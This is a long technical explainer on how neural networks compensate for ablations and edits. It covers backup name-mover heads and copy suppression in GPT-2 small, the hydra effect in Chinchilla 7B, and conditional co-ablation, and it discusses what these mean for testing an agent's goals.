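# Self-repair and redundant representations: how neural networks undo edits to their world models, and what this means for inferring goals

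## How researchers edit a network's picture of the world, and how an edit can fail to show

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks arrive at their outputs. Its basic experiment is to change something inside a network while it runs and observe what happens to the output. A change in one part of a network often triggers changes downstream that partly, and sometimes completely, cancel its effect on the output. This is called self-repair. A network may also represent the same information redundantly, in two places, so that when a researcher changes one copy, the other still influences the output. In both cases, an important part can look unimportant. This matters for inferring an artificial agent's goals, because a fairly direct test is to alter what the agent represents about its surroundings and see whether it acts accordingly.

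### Inside a transformer

Most of the evidence comes from transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer splits its input into tokens (words, pieces of words, or moves in a board game) and turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call the running vector at each token position a "residual stream". Each layer reads from this stream and adds its result to it, so at any depth the stream is the original token vector plus the results of all earlier layers.

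Each layer contains attention heads and a multilayer perceptron, or MLP. Attention heads move information between positions. A head at one token reads from the streams of other tokens (only earlier ones, in models that generate text) and adds information to its own token's stream. The heads in a layer work in parallel and add their outputs independently. The MLP works on one position at a time, passing the vector through a bank of simple nonlinear units called neurons. Whatever a component adds stays in the stream until a later component cancels it by writing the opposite. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that certain heads and neurons do this, which they called "memory management".

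After the last layer, the network normalizes the final vector, dividing it by a measure of its size, and multiplies it by a matrix that yields one score for each token in the vocabulary. These scores are called logits, and a higher logit means a more probable next token. Because the final vector is a sum, each logit is also a sum, and a researcher can calculate how much each head and MLP contributed to it. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) sets out this decomposition in full. The contributions add up neatly only while the divisor stays fixed, and removing a large contribution can change the divisor and so rescale all the others.

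### Probes, ablations and edits

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, give the example of a robot vacuum cleaner whose network takes in camera images and outputs motor commands. In between, the network computes numbers called activations. If a simple function can recover the robot's position on a floor plan from some of these activations, they are a world-state representation. The function is called a probe, and is usually a small classifier that researchers train on the activations without changing the network.

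An accurate probe shows that a network contains the information, but not that the network uses it. Li and colleagues give the example of a network whose activations have two parts. The first part holds the map, but all later computation uses only the second. A probe on the first part would score perfectly without explaining where the robot goes. To find out whether the network uses a representation, researchers have to alter it and observe the effect.

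Ablation, the cruder way to interfere, removes a component's contribution by replacing its output. Zero ablation substitutes zeros, mean ablation substitutes the component's average output over a set of inputs, and resample ablation substitutes its output on one other input. Zero is an arbitrary value for a network, and substituting it can push the network into states it never enters in normal use. The other two methods are gentler, but *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) points out that they delete only the information that varies across the chosen inputs.

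In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) show how researchers can control what an edit tests by choosing which second prompt supplies the replacement activations. In one example, a model is completing "The Colosseum is in", and some of its activations are overwritten with those from "The Louvre is in". The landmark changes, but the text is still in English and still needs a location to complete it. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) lists the replacement value, the output metric and the reference distribution among the choices that affect the outcome and that researchers often leave implicit.

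An edit is more ambitious. It overwrites activations or weights so that the network represents a different state of the world. *MetaOthello* (2026), a study of transformers trained on variants of the board game Othello, shows what this involves. A probe for the board supplies a direction in activation space for each square and each state that square can be in. To flip a disc, the researchers add that direction to the activations at each layer:

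h → h + γw

Here h is the activation vector, w is the probe's direction for the new state of the square, and γ is a number that sets the size of the push. They then check whether the moves the network predicts fit the altered board. Pushing at every layer steers the network most strongly, though according to the study it may overdo the intervention.

### Moving the goal

The same technique can also help test what an agent's goal is. Suppose an agent always walks east through a building that has a coin in its east room. It may be pursuing the coin, or it may have a habit of going east because the coin was always there in training. A researcher finds the activations that encode the coin's location and edits them to encode "west", without changing the camera image. If the agent now walks west, its representation of the coin's location is guiding its movement, which is evidence against pure habit.

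Suppose the agent still walks east. This is some evidence that it doesn't pursue the coin, because the probe now reads "west", which suggests the edit worked, and a supposed cause that can be changed without any effect usually isn't a cause. But the prediction that the agent would turn west assumed both that it pursues the coin and that the part of the network choosing its steps now represents the coin as being in the west. At least one of these assumptions is false, but the result doesn't show which. How far it should lower anyone's confidence in the goal depends on how likely the edit was to leave that part of the network unchanged.

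Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. Their agent, OpenAI's open-weight language model GPT-OSS-20B, had to reach a goal square on a grid described in text. Probes recovered a rough map of the grid from its activations. On 11-by-11 grids, a small nonlinear probe identified about 76 percent of cells correctly and placed the goal close to its true square. The map also helped to explain the agent's errors. On average, about 58 percent of its wrong moves would have been right if the decoded map had been accurate, so an agent can fail to reach a goal it is pursuing because its map is inaccurate.

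The researchers then replaced activations with those from grids where the agent or the goal was somewhere else. At the positions just after the prompt, including those where the probes had decoded the map, changing one layer at a time had no effect on behavior. If the study had stopped there, a hasty reader could have concluded that the decoded goal location played no part in producing the behavior.

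*ManipScope* (2026), a benchmark for robot control, avoids that kind of conclusion. Its researchers replaced a model's internal representation of the future with one from a run that had a different target, then measured whether the commanded movements now favored that other target. The commands changed, but the goal did not usefully transfer. The study states that this "does not establish that future representations have no goal influence". Such caution is justified because *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), for example, reports "redundant, distributed, and retargetable goal representations" in a trained agent.

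### Direct and total effect

Seeing how a network can undo an edit requires separating what the edit does by itself from what the rest of the network does in response. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, borrow the tools for this from the theory of causal inference. Let Y be the output of interest, such as one token's logit. Let Z be the component under study, which a researcher changes from its normal value to z′. Let M stand for all the other components, and m for the values they take in the untouched run. Then:

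Total effect = Y(set Z to z′) − Y(untouched)

Direct effect = Y(set Z to z′, hold M at m) − Y(untouched)

Researchers measure an edit's total effect by letting everything downstream respond to the change, and its direct effect by holding everything else fixed. In a transformer, the difference between the two effects is the network's response to the edit.

In an invented example, an early head adds 2.0 to the logit of the correct answer, a later head adds 0.3, and a suppressor subtracts 0.8. A researcher then removes the early head. The normalization divisor stays fixed, and no other contribution changes.

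| Component | Intact network | Early head removed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early head | 2.0 | 0.0 | −2.0 |
| Later head | 0.3 | 1.4 | +1.1 |
| Suppressor | −0.8 | −0.5 | +0.3 |
| Sum | 1.5 | 0.9 | −0.6 |

The direct effect of the removal is −2.0. The later head and the suppressor together add back 1.4. This compensation leaves a total effect of −0.6. Anyone who measured only the total effect would estimate the early head's contribution at less than a third of its value in the intact network. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026), a study of compression in language models, measures repair the same way, as the gap between the actual output and a baseline in which no other component responds to the removal. In the example, the baseline is 1.5 − 2.0 = −0.5 and the actual output is 0.9, so the gap is again 1.4.

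Edits to a world state are rarely this easy to assess. A coin's location has little direct effect on any output, because later layers first have to turn it into a step east or west. The researcher therefore has no figure like −2.0 to compare the result with, and has to ask instead what happened to the edited information as it passed through the network.

### Four ways to undo an edit

A network can keep its behavior after an edit through a backup component, weakened erasure, a redundant copy or recomputation. All four operate within a single run with the weights frozen, so they rely on mechanisms the network already had. A damaged network can also recover when researchers train it further, but training changes the weights and can build new mechanisms.

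A **backup component** matters little in the intact network but much more once another component is removed. In the example above, the later head is a backup. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, compares such cases to a puzzle from the philosophy of causation, in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it, but if she had not thrown, Billy's would have broken it a moment later. Whether the bottle breaks therefore does not depend on Suzy's throw, even though her throw broke it.

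Backups are also hard to spot in advance. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove that a perfectly dormant backup can match a useless component in activation, gradient and ablation effect while the network is intact. To find backups, they ablate each candidate with the primary component present and again with it removed, and look for candidates whose ablation has a larger effect in the second case.

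**Weakened erasure.** The suppressor in the example was already counteracting what the early head wrote, and with that head gone it has less to counteract. Unlike a backup, it does not take over the head's function. McGrath and colleagues illustrate the difference with a toy model where the output is y = x + f and x normally equals the input u. With pure erasure, f = −x, so y is zero regardless of x. With pure repair, f is zero while x is intact and equals u once someone tampers with x, so y is always u. Removing x leaves y unchanged in both cases, but under pure erasure x had no influence on y even before it was removed.

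Erasure can also mislead in the other direction. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (2023) identifies heads in a four-layer transformer that consistently remove what earlier heads wrote, so measuring the earlier heads' direct effects overstates their influence.

Real networks mix backup and erasure, and telling them apart requires a more targeted intervention. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* compared two interventions on heads that retrieve information from earlier in the text. One ablated the heads entirely, and the other removed their output only from the direct input to certain later heads. Backup heads increased their contribution only after the full ablation, which suggests that they respond to changes in the wider computation. Copy-suppression heads, which lower the score of the token the model is about to predict, did increase their contribution after the narrower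 intervention. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that what looks like self-repair is generally this kind of opposition weakening when the component it counteracts is ablated.

**Redundant copies.** The network encodes the coin's location twice, and the edit changes only one encoding, so the other still encodes "east". In Mueller's analogy, both rocks hit the bottle at the same instant. A search for components that changed their behavior may find none, because nothing needed repair. If either of two parts is enough to produce a behavior, corrupting just one in a normal run has no visible effect. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore suggest reversing the experiment, because restoring one part in an otherwise corrupted run brings the behavior back. As of 2024, Mueller knew of no group of components in a large language model whose effects overlapped so completely.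 More often, he noted, each component has some visible effect of its own.

**Recomputation.** The network may also recompute the original state from whatever the edit left unchanged. This is easy for a transformer because later attention heads can read the unedited streams at other positions, and in the coin example the camera image still shows the coin in the east. Li and colleagues note that a transformer may read and write its world model at several layers, so an effective edit may have to reach several layers too. A probe can help distinguish recomputation from a redundant copy. If the network recomputes the state, a probe just after the edit reads "west" and one some layers later reads "east" again. If the network has a second copy, a probe on that copy reads "east" throughout.

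Arghal and colleagues changed their agent's choice of action only when they overwrote all layers at once, and only at the tokens that spelled out the grid or at the token immediately before the action. This result fits recomputation and redundant copies spread over many layers equally well. The intervention is also very blunt. Overwriting every layer at the grid tokens is close to giving the model a different grid, and overwriting every layer at the last token before the action, if that includes the top layer, just copies in the other run's answer. Arghal and colleagues call these experiments preliminary and leave open whether the decoded map causally affects the agent's behavior.

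## Backup attention heads in GPT-2 small

The first known case of self-repair in a language model comes from GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019. The model has 144 attention heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers, which is few enough to test one by one. The experiments use a simple task in which the model should complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", the indirect object, rather than "John", the subject. They remove heads rather than edit a world state, but no other case shows in as much detail how a network compensates for a missing part.

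### The name movers and their backups

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, measured the model's margin, the logit of the correct name minus that of the other name. Across 100,000 sentences of this kind, the margin averaged 3.56, and the model preferred the correct name 99.3 percent of the time. To find the heads responsible, they replaced one head's direct contribution to the logits with its contribution on a similar sentence containing three unrelated names. The replacement carries no information about which name is correct, so if the margin falls, the head was helping the model prefer the correct name.

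Three heads stood out: 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (layer, then head, both counted from zero). At the end of the sentence they attend mostly to "Mary" and copy that name to the output, so Wang and colleagues called them name movers. They depend on earlier heads. Some of these detect that "John" occurs twice, and others use this to steer the name movers' attention away from "John". In effect the model lists the names, discards the repeated one and outputs the other. Two other heads, 10.7 and 11.10, also attend to "Mary" but lower its logit.

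The researchers then knocked out all three name movers at once, replacing their outputs with their average outputs on the three-name sentences. The margin fell by only 5 percent, although losing these heads should have made it collapse. When the researchers repeated their search in the damaged model, they found other heads now writing "Mary" to the output, and called the eight strongest "backup name movers".

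Four of these eight heads look like weak name movers. Two attend equally to both names and copy both, one favors "John", and one attends to the second "John" and writes against it. Wang and colleagues included heads outside the other groups that moved the margin by more than 2 percent, a cutoff they acknowledge is arbitrary. The count of eight therefore depends partly on that cutoff, which matters because later researchers graded their methods against this list.

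Wang and colleagues guessed that the backup heads came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. But McGrath and colleagues later found compensation in models trained without dropout.

### Effects that do not add up

Gong and colleagues repeated the removal in 2026, using zeros in place of averages and a single sentence template. The intact margin was 2.57. They compared the damage from removing heads together with the sum of the damage from removing each one alone:

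| Heads removed | Separate effects, summed | Effect of removing them together |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Removing all eleven heads does 1.9 times the damage expected from their separate effects. For random sets of the same size, the actual and expected damage are roughly equal. The excess arises because each group can compensate for the loss of the other, so the full damage appears only when both are removed.

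Even then, about half the margin remains, and the model still ranks the right name higher in about 71 percent of the prompts. The heads' direct contributions partly explain this. In the intact model, the name movers add 2.52 to the margin and the backups add 0.57, while the other 133 heads together subtract 0.77. With the name movers gone, the backups add 1.68 and the other heads add 0.39. The backups' contribution rises by 1.11 and the other heads' by 1.16, so about half of the compensation among the heads comes from heads not listed as backups.

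### Copy suppression

A good part of that other half comes from heads 10.7 and 11.10, the two that lower the logit of the correct name. This looks perverse if one studies only sentences about Mary and John. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, showed that for head 10.7 it is one instance of something the head does across ordinary text. Their example is "All's fair in love and", and the mechanism has three steps:

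1. Earlier layers predict a word that has already appeared in the text, in this case "love".
2. Head 10.7 picks up this prediction and attends back to the earlier "love".
3. The head lowers the logit of "love", which leaves more probability for "war".

Part of the evidence comes from the head's weights. In a simplified setting with one predicted token, the head's attention favored that token for about 96 percent of the vocabulary. For about 85 percent of tokens, attending to the token made it one of the ten that the head pushed down most. When the researchers deleted everything the head does except these two operations, 76.9 percent of its effect on the model's predictions for web text remained.

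In the sentence about the store, the name movers (mainly 9.6 and 9.9) write "Mary" into the residual stream. Head 10.7 detects this prediction, attends to "Mary" and lowers its logit, but not enough to change the answer. Without the name movers, head 10.7 has much less of a prediction to detect. When McDougall and colleagues replaced only the input that the suppressing heads receive from the name movers, the heads' preference for "Mary" over "John" almost disappeared. The suppressing heads then lower the logit of "Mary" by less, and this weakened erasure partly restores its margin over "John".

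To measure suppression's share of the self-repair, McDougall and colleagues added up the changes in each later head's direct contribution to the margin after the removal. The two suppressing heads accounted for 39 percent of the total, on one task in one small model. These heads also compensate for each other. When 10.7 pushes a word down, 11.10 has less to respond to. Removing 10.7 therefore makes 11.10 suppress harder, so the test underestimates 10.7's effect as well.

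Backup heads react to the name movers in the opposite way, attending less to "Mary" because of what the name movers write. When the name movers are removed, the backups attend to her name more and copy it. The reason is only partly clear. The suppressing heads respond mainly to the part of the name movers' output that directly raises the logit of "Mary", although other parts matter as well. Deleting that part made little difference to most backups, so some other signal must be reducing their attention to "Mary", and McDougall and colleagues did not identify it. Ahmad and colleagues interpret the backups as always counteracting the name movers, since all seven heads that fit their account already oppose the name movers' signal in the intact model.

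### Why testing one head at a time misses them

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, explain the backups' low scores by comparing what happens when a researcher corrupts one head in a normal run and when the researcher restores it in a corrupted run. The results are related by

effect of corrupting the head = effect of restoring the head + interaction

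where the interaction is the extent to which the head's effect depends on what the rest of the model is carrying. For backups it is negative. While the name movers are working, a backup's contribution makes little difference, so corrupting it barely shows.

Restoring heads instead, as Heimersheim and Nanda suggest, also misses some important heads. The heads that detect the repeated "John" matter only if later heads can use their signal, so they score close to zero when restored alone in a corrupted run. The two experiments can also rank heads differently. With three unrelated names as the corruption, their rankings had a correlation of about 0.5 in GPT-2 small and only 0.15 in the larger GPT-2 medium.

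### Conditional co-ablation

Wang and colleagues found the backups because they happened to remove all the name movers at once and look again. Conditional co-ablation, the method of Gong and colleagues, turns this into a procedure. The researcher supplies a primary set S, here the three name movers, and scores every other head u in five steps:

1. Run the intact model and record its logits, z₀.
2. Remove u alone and record the logits, z(u). The change z₀ − z(u) is the head's effect in the intact model.
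3. Restore u, remove S and record z(S).
4. Remove u as well and record z(S, u). The change z(S) − z(S, u) is the head's effect once S is gone.
5. Subtract the size of the first effect from the size of the second:

score(u) = E[z(S) − z(S, u)] − E[z₀ − z(u)]

The function E is the variance of the logit changes across the vocabulary, with each token weighted by the probability that the intact model gave it, averaged over the prompts. A change that raises every logit equally counts as zero, since it would leave the prediction unchanged. A head that matters equally in both conditions also scores zero, however important it is. The method doesn't require gradients or the correct answers.

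The subtraction also captures interactions among more than two heads. A backup head might become active only when two particular name movers are removed together, and removing them one at a time would miss this. Gong and colleagues prove that the change in a head's effect on the logits equals the sum of all its interactions with the three removed heads, whether singly, in pairs or all at once, so researchers can get this total without testing each combination.

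#### Why the intact model may not be enough

The argument for removing S first rests on a small constructed example. Suppose a network's logits are

z = base + [q + (1 − q)b]w

Here w is a push toward the right answer, and q is 1 while the primary heads are present and 0 once they are removed. A backup head's activation, b, is normally 1 and becomes 0 when that head is removed. A second head also has an activation of 1, but the formula omits it because nothing downstream uses it.

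While q is 1, the bracket equals 1 whatever the value of b, so removing the backup changes nothing. Nudging it changes nothing either, because the derivative with respect to b is (1 − q)w, which is zero. The same is true of the useless head, so any score built from activations, gradients and single ablations must rank the two equally. If q is 0, the bracket becomes b, and the answer depends entirely on the backup. Removing the backup then removes the answer, while removing the useless head still does nothing.

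This proves that such a network can exist, but not that GPT-2 small is one. Its backups are not perfectly dormant, since they add 0.57 to the intact margin. The proof also covers only measurements of one head at a time, so it doesn't rule out finding backups by comparing heads with each other. Without removing anything, Gong and colleagues ranked heads by how closely the size of their output rose and fell with that of the name movers. They found the backups this way almost as well as with their own method.

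#### Finding the backups

They graded each ranking by its AUC, the probability that it places a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head. Guessing gives 0.5. Conditional co-ablation reached 0.941, and the ranking by shared activity reached 0.93. The best of the standard scores computed on the intact model, a gradient method called AtP*, reached 0.665. Measuring each head's effect only after the removal gave 0.758, because heads that were already important before the removal also rank high. Ranking heads by the difference between their AtP* scores before and after the removal raised the AUC for AtP* to 0.938. The gain therefore comes from comparing the two conditions, and how the effect is measured matters much less.

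Despite its AUC of 0.941, conditional co-ablation ranks only four of the eight backups among its top eight heads, and about six in its top twenty. The test is also somewhat circular, because Wang and colleagues identified the backups by their direct contributions after the knockout. A ranking by the change in direct contribution scores higher than conditional co-ablation, at 0.971. To check for this circularity, Gong and colleagues drew up a second list of five heads, three of them from the original eight, using only attention patterns, weights and contributions in the intact model. On this list their method scored 0.983, while removing heads one at a time scored 0.444.

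The backup heads respond to the loss of the name movers in particular, not to any sufficiently damaging removal. To test this, the researchers searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, damage to the margin and overall change in the output. When they removed these sets instead of the name movers, the AUC averaged 0.40, slightly worse than guessing.

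#### Freezing the response

A head can become more active after a removal without repairing anything. In the freezing test, the researchers removed the name movers and held eight chosen heads at their outputs from the intact model. These heads still made their normal contribution but could not respond to the removal. If they had been compensating for it, freezing them should make the margin fall further than removing the name movers alone.

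Freezing the eight documented backups caused a further drop of 0.57, and freezing the top eight heads from conditional co-ablation caused one of 0.90. For random sets of eight, the drop averaged 0.27 but varied widely. This is good evidence that the selected heads contribute to the repair. It doesn't show that they are the backups, because freezing the top eight from AtP* caused a drop of 1.36, and none of those heads is on the documented list. Copy suppression could account for some of this, since a suppressing head frozen in its intact state would keep suppressing at full strength.

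#### Completing the circuit

Wang and colleagues had argued that an explanation of a circuit should be complete, meaning that removing the same heads from the circuit and from the full model should affect both alike. Their own 26-head circuit passed the easier versions of this test but failed the hardest one. When they searched for the heads whose removal would best expose a difference, they found sets for which the margins of the circuit and the full model differed by up to 3.09, or 87 percent of the original margin.

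Gong and colleagues used a narrower measure, comparing how much removing the name movers reduces the margin in the full model and in a circuit with all other heads replaced by averages. The difference between the two reductions is the circuit's incompleteness. It was 0.47 without the backups. Adding the top eight heads from conditional co-ablation reduced it to 0.24, lower than the documented circuit's 0.30, while adding eight random heads gave 0.50.

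However, a small gap is weak evidence that the right heads were found. Ranking heads by their effects measured only after the removal gave the smallest gap, 0.18, but only one of the top eight heads in that ranking is a documented backup, and freezing those eight caused a drop of only 0.03.

### Other mechanisms and other models

Backup heads have been documented for only this one task in GPT-2 small, so wider tests need another standard of success. Gong and colleagues first ran twelve tests in GPT-2 small, removing four different kinds of heads with three forms of prompt for each. For every remaining head, they measured how much repair was lost when they froze it, using prompts that had not been used for scoring. The method's scores correlated positively with this measure in 11 of the 12 tests. But the average rank correlation was only 0.12, and for one of the four kinds of heads it was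 0.03, so the scores only weakly predict how much any given head contributes to repair.

The second test covered eight other models, from 160 million to 8 billion parameters. The task was to continue a random sequence of tokens on its second appearance. Models do this with induction heads, which find the earlier occurrence of a token and copy what followed it. The researchers removed the four strongest induction heads, then ten more heads chosen by conditional co-ablation. In all eight models, removing these ten did more damage than removing ten random heads, 6.7 times as much on average. Ten heads chosen by AtP*, run on the intact model, did slightly better at 6.9 times. So conditional co-ablation finds important heads in other models, but this test gives no reason to prefer it to a score computed on the intact model. The test also measures only further damage, which removing a head can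 cause even if the head was never dormant.

Some circuits seem to have no compact backup. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) traced circuits for the concept of animacy in four models, removed each circuit's connections and ran the same search on what was left. The second search found no circuit in any of the models that performed the task to any meaningful degree. Because this search ran after the removal, it did not miss a backup simply because the backup was inactive in the intact model. It could still have missed one spread thinly over many connections.

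The main practical limit of conditional co-ablation is that the researcher must already know the primary set. Partial knowledge is enough in GPT-2 small, where the AUC is still 0.94 with only one of the three name movers as the primary set. Including wrong heads does more harm, and adding four unrelated heads to the three name movers lowers the AUC to 0.74. The primary heads in this task were easy to find because they had large direct effects on the answer. Researchers rarely have such a clue for a world-state representation, and if editing it leaves behavior unchanged, they do not yet know whether it belongs in the primary set.

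## The hydra effect in a 7-billion-parameter model

Researchers found backup heads in GPT-2 small, a tiny model by current standards, on one artificial task. In 2023 McGrath and colleagues at Google DeepMind found similar compensation in a model more than fifty times larger. They had wanted to automate ablation studies, removing one component after another, which led them to examine how the rest of the network changes after each removal.

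The model, Chinchilla 7B, has 32 layers. The researchers treated all the heads in a layer as one unit, an attention layer. The prompts were 1,209 unfinished factual statements, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", which the model should complete with "baseball". The researchers always measured at the last position in the prompt, using the logit of the token that the intact model ranks first there.

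### Ablation does less damage than expected

The researchers measured each layer's importance in two ways. The first, unembedding, calculates how much the layer itself adds to the top token's logit, relative to the average over the vocabulary, with the normalization divisor fixed at its value in the intact model. This very nearly equals the size of the layer's direct effect.

The second measure was the total effect of resample ablation. The researchers took replacements from 15 other prompts in the dataset, one at a time, and averaged the 15 resulting changes in the top token's logit. Unlike an average activation, each replacement is a vector that the layer actually produces on some prompt. The drawback is noise, since individual replacements varied a lot even though they brought the layer's contribution close to zero on average.

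McGrath and colleagues found that, for most layers and prompts, ablating a layer lowered the logit by less than the layer had been adding. They had expected ablation to show the larger effect, because removing a layer that adds 2.0 to the logit should lower the logit by 2.0, or by more if later layers needed its output. The layer's direct contribution and the effect of ablating it were also poorly correlated except in the late layers, where few layers remain downstream to respond.

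Damage to later layers can't explain this, since it would make the logit fall further. Something downstream must have been adding to the logit after the removal. To find it, the researchers unembedded every layer's output in the intact run and again with a chosen layer ablated, then compared the layers' contributions.

### Layer 18 and layer 20

In one of their examples, attention layer 18 contributed strongly to the top token. When the researchers ablated it, attention layer 20 contributed much more, while the other attention layers hardly changed. They called this the hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when someone cuts one off. They admit the name doesn't quite fit, since sometimes only one layer compensates, and usually only partially.

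The MLPs responded differently. In the intact run, several later MLPs lowered the logit of the top token. After the ablation they still did so, in much the same pattern across layers, but more weakly. The copy-suppression heads in GPT-2 small also show this weakened erasure, but here it occurs in whole MLPs.

The erasing MLPs respond to the prediction the model is already forming, so their neurons may have no clear meaning in terms of the input. This is a problem for researchers, who often try to explain a neuron by the kind of text that activates it.

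### Two toy functions

Either response can hide a removal completely, as McGrath and colleagues' toy model shows. Its output is y = x + f, where x normally equals the input u and f is the downstream response. Under erasure, f = −x. Under self-repair, f = 0 if x = u, and f = u otherwise. The table shows the effect of setting x to zero.

| | f, intact | y, intact | f, with x = 0 | y, with x = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
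| Erasure | −u | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Self-repair | 0 | u | u | u |

In both rows, removing x leaves y unchanged, so the total effect is zero. The direct effect is −u, because removing x while holding f at its intact value lowers the output by u, and the downstream response is +u. Since the response is the same in both rows, its size can't be used to distinguish erasure from self-repair. The rows differ in the value of f in the intact network, which is negative under erasure and zero under self-repair. In Chinchilla, this difference separates the late MLPs, which were already lowering the output, from attention layer 20, which was not.

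The self-repair function restores the output only when x is zero. If x is half of u, then f = u and the output overshoots to 1.5u. A function that repaired every change to x would be f = u − x, which differs from erasure only by the constant u. Both functions rise at the same rate as x falls. Ahmad and colleagues later measured such rates in other models by changing a component's signal in steps.

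### Compensation across all the layers

A few striking examples could be flukes, so McGrath and colleagues repeated the procedure for every attention layer and every MLP on all 1,209 prompts, about 77,000 combinations of layer and prompt. For each combination they calculated a compensatory effect. When the ablated component is the attention layer at depth m, in a network of L layers, the formula is

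CE = Σ ΔDE(attention layer l), for l = m + 1 to L
  + Σ ΔDE(MLP l), for l = m to L

ΔDE = (direct effect in the ablated run) − (direct effect in the intact run)

Here "direct effect" means the layer's own contribution to the top token's logit. The compensatory effect is the sum of the changes in the contributions of all components downstream of the ablation. The sum over MLPs starts at layer m because each layer's MLP comes after its attention heads. In the invented example with the early head, the later head's +1.1 and the suppressor's +0.3 give a compensatory effect of 1.4.

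The formula counts every downstream change, whether or not it compensates for the ablation. Early layers contribute almost nothing directly to the logit, yet ablating them has large total effects because so much later computation depends on them. For these layers, the sum mostly reflects how the disruption spreads rather than compensation. The sum is small for the last few layers because few components remain to change, so the formula is informative mainly for the layers in between.

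For each attention layer, the researchers fitted a straight line relating the layer's direct effect to the compensatory effect across the 1,209 prompts. The variance explained measures how well the direct effect predicts the compensatory effect, while the slope measures how much of the loss the network makes up. Suppose a layer adds 1.0 to the logit on one prompt and 2.0 on another, and after ablation the network restores 0.7 and 1.4. The line then explains all of the variance, but its slope is 0.7, so 30 percent of the loss remains.

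The variance explained peaked at 92 percent, at layer 23 of 32. There, the downstream layers responded very consistently, compensating more on prompts where the removed layer had contributed more. The slope was below one at every layer past layer 13, so on average the network did not fully restore the logit. Compensation was strongest at the middle layers, where it restored about 70 percent of the loss.

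#### From attention to MLPs

The kind of response depended on the depth of the ablated layer. When the researchers ablated earlier layers, changes in later attention layers contributed more than changes in the MLPs. By layer 22, the MLPs' response was considerably more predictive, and at layer 23, almost all of the response came from MLPs erasing less.

This makes the 92 percent weaker evidence that one part of the network takes over from another. McGrath and colleagues at one point attribute the figure to the hydra effect, but at layer 23 hardly any attention layer grows to replace the one they removed, and the regular response is mostly weakened erasure. The example with layers 18 and 20 is better evidence of replacement, though it is only an example.

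The difference affects how misleading an ablation is. If layer 20 takes over when layer 18 is ablated, the ablation understates what layer 18 contributed in the intact network. If late MLPs were already cancelling most of what layer 23 wrote, the small total effect is a fairly accurate estimate of layer 23's contribution to the final answer, and the direct effect overstates it. McGrath and colleagues raise the related question of whether to credit an answer to the layer that produced it in the intact network or to the circuits that would have produced it without that layer.

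Self-repair undoes a different share of an ablation's effect at different depths, so ranking layers by total effect can put a well-compensated layer below a less important one. If the share were 70 percent at every layer, all the layers would look less important than they are, but their order would still be right. McGrath and colleagues asked whether targeted ablations could map a network while allowing for this compensation, and Gong and colleagues' conditional co-ablation is one later attempt.

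### Is dropout the cause?

Researchers reasonably guessed that dropout produced GPT-2's backup heads. A network that depended on a single head would do badly whenever dropout silenced that head's output, so training should favor networks with substitutes. If this were the whole explanation, self-repair might be peculiar to older models. OpenAI trained GPT-2 with a dropout rate of 0.1, but developers now generally train large language models without dropout, according to *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining* (Liu, Bauer and Manning, 2025).

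DeepMind trained Chinchilla 7B without any form of dropout, including the variants that skip whole layers at random. The model still compensates, so compensation does not require dropout. McGrath and colleagues write that they "disprove" the hypothesis that dropout causes it. They are right that dropout isn't a general explanation, but it may still have given GPT-2 more backups than the model would otherwise have had.

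A direct test would train the same model with and without dropout and compare how it responds to ablation. Liu and colleagues trained such pairs, but they measured how easily the models could be edited, not self-repair. They tried to edit versions of BERT, an older language model that fills in missing words, to give a new answer to a factual question across several phrasings. With MEND, a method that changes the weights, edits succeeded slightly more often in the models without dropout. The researchers suggest that dropout leads a network to store several independent copies of a fact, so an edit is more likely to miss some. With ReFT, which changes the activations and so is closer to editing a world state, they found no significant difference.

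Comparisons between existing models are harder to interpret. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted whole layers from four GPT-2 and four Pythia models. GPT-2's predictions changed less, and the researchers suspected that dropout had made the GPT-2 models more redundant. But GPT-2 also has fewer parameters per layer, so deleting a layer removes less.

In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that in five of seven model families, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer added. The researchers suggest that dropout may explain the two exceptions, GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi, though these families differ from the others in other ways too. If dropout is the reason, it discourages at least one kind of opposition between layers, which complicates the idea that it simply makes networks more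 prone to compensate.

#### The natural dropout conjecture

It is unclear why a network trained without dropout would learn to compensate for a missing layer. Nobody removes layers in ordinary use, so this ability seems to waste parameters. McGrath and colleagues suggest that it might help during training. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights in small steps, might occasionally break a component, and a network with a substitute ready would then lose less performance. They call this "natural dropout".

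They stress that this is only a conjecture, and they report no measurements of components breaking during training. They mention superposition, in which a network packs more features into its activations than it has dimensions, as an alternative that others have proposed. Lad and colleagues offer another explanation that doesn't require breakage. The residual stream lets information reach the output by many short routes that skip most layers, so training might produce something like an ensemble of shallow networks, none of which is indispensable. On that account, the robustness is a by-product of the architecture and need not benefit the network.

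### Logits or features

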